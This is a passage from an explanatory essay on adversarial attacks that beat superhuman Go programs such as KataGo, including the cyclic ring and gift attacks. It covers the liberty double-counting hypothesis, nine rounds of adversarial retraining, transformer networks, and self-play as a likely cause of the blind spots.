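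KataGo misjudges a general kind of position, since a person could hardly have reproduced the attack in so many different games if it had depended on an exact arrangement of stones. Such positions rarely occur in ordinary play. The first section described this pattern, in which errors cluster where training provided little experience, as a sign of faulty judgement.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, at settings where even the best human players would almost never win. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022) used a similar method to train opponents against a copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that these opponents won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. They estimate that the copy with 800 visits played at a level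 between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman.

A program can resist an attack without good judgement. As the cyclic adversary improved against strong versions of KataGo, it began to lose more often to a very early, much weaker version. The expert who studied these games suspected that the weak network survived without seeing the trap, because some of the many unnecessary defensive moves it made when far ahead happened to save its group.

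### Wrong objective or faulty judgement?

The cyclic attack on KataGo with search clearly exploits an error in evaluation. The program selects moves by their estimated chance of winning, and that estimate is wrong for one kind of position. These games provide no evidence that the program aims for some other result. When it searches long enough to find the danger, it usually switches to a move that saves its ring of stones.

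That conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the policy, because programmers wrote the search's objective, while the policy had to learn any objective it has. KataGo's policy also loses every game to the cyclic adversary, but this may be because it copied the search accurately. In the ten positions from lost games, a search of 1,600 visits, slightly more than KataGo used in training, chose a losing move every time. The researchers picked those games because KataGo had lost them, so they don't show how often its searches fail in cyclic positions. Still, if such positions occurred in training, many of the visit shares would have favoured the wrong move. A policy that copied those shares would fail in the same way as one that compared outcomes using a mistaken estimate.

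The passing attack reveals more about the policy, because the policy's move there differs from what even a short search would choose. This is a failure of *same behaviour*, though only in positions that ordinary games almost never produce. The pass could come from a wrong objective, such as controlling most of the board whatever the scoring rules. Faulty judgement is enough to explain it, though, because the value head, which learned from actual results, made the same mistake. A habit that involves no estimate of the outcome would explain it equally well.

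The adversary's own network shows that such networks can avoid this error. It predicted a win rate of 98.6% in the passing games and won 98.8%. Unlike KataGo, it had been trained on thousands of these positions. Its accuracy suggests that KataGo lacked relevant experience, but doesn't show whether correcting only KataGo's estimate of the outcome would have stopped its policy from passing.

The same question arises for the cyclic attack. The channels at layer 26 would be a natural place to try the test proposed earlier for chess and Go networks, which edits the estimate only in the copy of the activity that goes to the policy head.

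## Why do Go networks misjudge encircling groups, and does retraining help?

In the cyclic attack, KataGo's network rates a ring of its own stones as safe until the adversary is about to capture it. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested in an online discussion of the attack that the network counts some of the ring's liberties more than once. Retraining has since corrected most of these misjudgements, but new versions of the attack have kept working.

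### Counting by passing sums along

The KataGo network that lost to the original attack was mainly convolutional, which means that each layer computes its values for a point on the board from the previous layer's values for that point and its immediate neighbours. A long group may have liberties at both ends, so the network has to carry a count of them across the board one step at a time. Wu suggests that it does this with running sums. At each stone, it would take the sum arriving from one side, add the liberties next to that stone, and pass the result to the other side.

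This works for three stones in a row in open space. The stones at the ends each touch three empty points, and the middle stone touches two. At the middle stone, the total is its own 2 plus 3 from each side, or 8, which is correct. At the left stone, it is its own 3 plus 5 from the right, again 8. More steps add nothing, because the sums stop at the ends of the row. The method also works for groups with branches, as long as only one route connects any two stones. (An empty point that touches the group from several sides needs a small correction, which Wu includes.)

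Suppose 16 stones form a closed ring with three liberties left, each next to a different stone. At a stone that touches none of these liberties, the clockwise sum has gone all the way round after 16 steps and is 3. The anticlockwise sum is also 3, so the total is 6. After 32 steps, the total is 12. The network had 40 blocks, and if each carries information two points, a sum could go round this ring five times. If one of the stones that touch no liberty changes colour, the other 15 form an open chain, and the total at every stone returns to 3.

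A network that made this mistake would treat a ring with three liberties as if it had a dozen, and so would not defend it. To count correctly, it would have to keep track of which points it had already counted. Wu compares the error to a common bug in which a program follows links without recording where it has been. Such a program works on branching structures but fails on loops. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, should cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

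### How strong is the evidence?

Wu's best evidence comes from breaking rings, as Wang and colleagues also did. The misjudgement then disappears, even if KataGo's stones still surround the group inside. It also makes no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the group inside. So the error depends on the closed loop, which answers a commenter who doubted the hypothesis because KataGo can solve other problems that involve liberties inside a group.

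Wu also estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't safe for some other reason. A simple count that fails only on such rings would therefore be right in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens, or at least that convolution and scarce data are the main reasons for the error. But nobody has found the running sums inside the network. Researchers could look for them by training a probe to read the number of liberties from the network's activity on ordinary groups, then applying it to rings. If the hypothesis is right, the probe's reading should be too high for a closed ring and fall when the ring is broken. Lowering the internal count should also make the policy defend the ring.

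In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu was more guarded about the cause. He described another rule that, like the running sums, works on ordinary groups but fails on groups that form a ring. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players usually call an eye false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because the stones around it may then be captured separately. In a ring, those stones can be connected through the rest of the ring, so two eyes that look false may keep the whole group alive.

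### Adding rings to the training games

In December 2022, KataGo's volunteers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu saw a large change in the move probabilities and value estimates for many ring positions. This supports the view that ordinary self-play had supplied too few examples.

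Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how far the improvement went. The original adversary never beat the retrained KataGo, but after they trained it further against that network, it won 92% of games. This extra training took 8% of the compute used for the defence. The adversary still captured a ring, though a larger and more oblong one.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. In this *gift attack*, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits per move, well above the 64 at which they consider the program superhuman. It did much worse when KataGo searched longer.

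### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then tried to exhaust the possible attacks through repeated rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played the adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games when it used 256 visits, and it remained good at beating the earlier ones. Yet the adversary from the ninth round won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. The table compares this result with the other defences, but the differences between rows aren't a reliable ranking because each program faced an adversary trained specifically against it.

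| Program attacked | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% |

Every adversary in the nine rounds attacked a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences matter little to a human defender. An amateur can capture the group inside before the ring is captured. If retraining had replaced a faulty count with a correct one, KataGo should have improved at defending all these rings together. Instead, it seems to have learned to defend particular kinds of ring, with limited transfer to others.

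The defence did make attacks harder. A fresh adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defence also made KataGo weaker overall. With both programs using 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version that had been through the nine rounds. The attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defence, so covering many more kinds of ring this way would take a lot of computation.

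### A network without convolution

Each layer of a transformer can combine information from any part of the board, so the network doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, says this is why the team hoped a transformer would handle rings better. Wu said before the test that the result "could go either way".

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch on its own self-play games. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the strongest professionals. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary. Even the original adversary, never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, though that adversary should be too weak to win any games by ordinary means. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

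So convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, although it may make it worse. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer blocks substantially reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed network remained vulnerable, and they leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

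### Training against an equal

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that only plays an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may stop exploring, and settle on a way of judging groups that works well enough in those games. For example, if both players rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it. The ring then usually survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the rating.

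One of the transformer's losses offers some support. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games against professionals. The program won two and lost the other after misplaying the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening that was a known weakness of earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had fixed this weakness with hand-made training positions, which the transformer never saw. Self-play thus seems to have left the same weakness in two different kinds of network.

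The nine-round experiment shows that adding a different opponent isn't enough if that opponent keeps using one narrow strategy. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of players, but haven't tested this on the ring problem. The idea that self-play causes the problem is therefore still a hypothesis, reached mostly by ruling out convolution.

Wu's account can be adapted to the transformer result by separating the faulty counting method from how the network implements it. A transformer can combine information from distant points in one layer, but it still has to work out which stones are connected and avoid counting the same liberty twice. It could learn to add up the liberties of different parts of a group without checking for overlap, because that would also be right in nearly every training game. This version still relies on the scarcity of rings and a shortcut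 that fails on loops, but drops the claim that passing sums between neighbours is essential. It is harder to test because it leaves open exactly how the network counts. Self-play fits easily into this version as the reason rings stay rare.

### Go programs in 2026

KataGo now judges most ring positions correctly, but no one has shown that it can withstand an adversary trained specifically against its current network. Wu told Go Magic that hand-made examples had fixed the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem was "still unsolved". Rings vary in liberties, eye size and the groups they are fighting, so some combination is always likely to be missing from the training games. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training on particular blind spots was continuing through 2025, and small networks with few layers may be especially weak when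 very large groups are in danger.

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. According to KataGo's project news, the first official version to support them came out in July 2026, self-play began switching to them in late August, and the highest-rated network is now a transformer. The announcements report gains in strength and efficiency but give no results against cyclic adversaries. The earlier transformer lost to such adversaries, so the switch can't be assumed to solve the problem. Those losses don't show how often the new networks would lose, though, because the new networks are stronger and come from a project that has trained on rings for years.

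Wu also checked test positions in three other open-source programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that their policies and value estimates were badly wrong about rings. Tseng and colleagues also list Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. Golaxy and FineArt are commercial Chinese programs, and when Wu commented, the evidence that they were vulnerable was a video of misjudged test positions, which is weaker than a series of lost games.

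### Exact rules, uneven experience

KataGo had the exact rules and the correct objective throughout. The positions that volunteers added in December 2022 changed only how often encircling groups appeared in training, and that was enough to change how KataGo evaluated them. This strengthens the case that the original failure came from inaccurate evaluation rather than from a wrong objective.

An exact objective gave so little protection because errors in rare games barely change the average loss. In AlphaZero's loss, a completely wrong prediction of the result has an error of 4. If rings matter in 0.1% of games, getting every position in those games completely wrong adds at most 0.004 to the average loss. Reducing the average error on everything else by 0.004 would lower the loss as much as correcting all of those predictions. The policy head has no separate protection, since it is trained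 to match searches that rely on the same predictions.

The gift attack shows that supplying a rule directly to the network may not be enough for it to learn when the rule matters. KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Yet in the gift positions, the network's predictions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The rule almost never affects the best move in ordinary games, so training provided very few examples from which the network could learn when it does.
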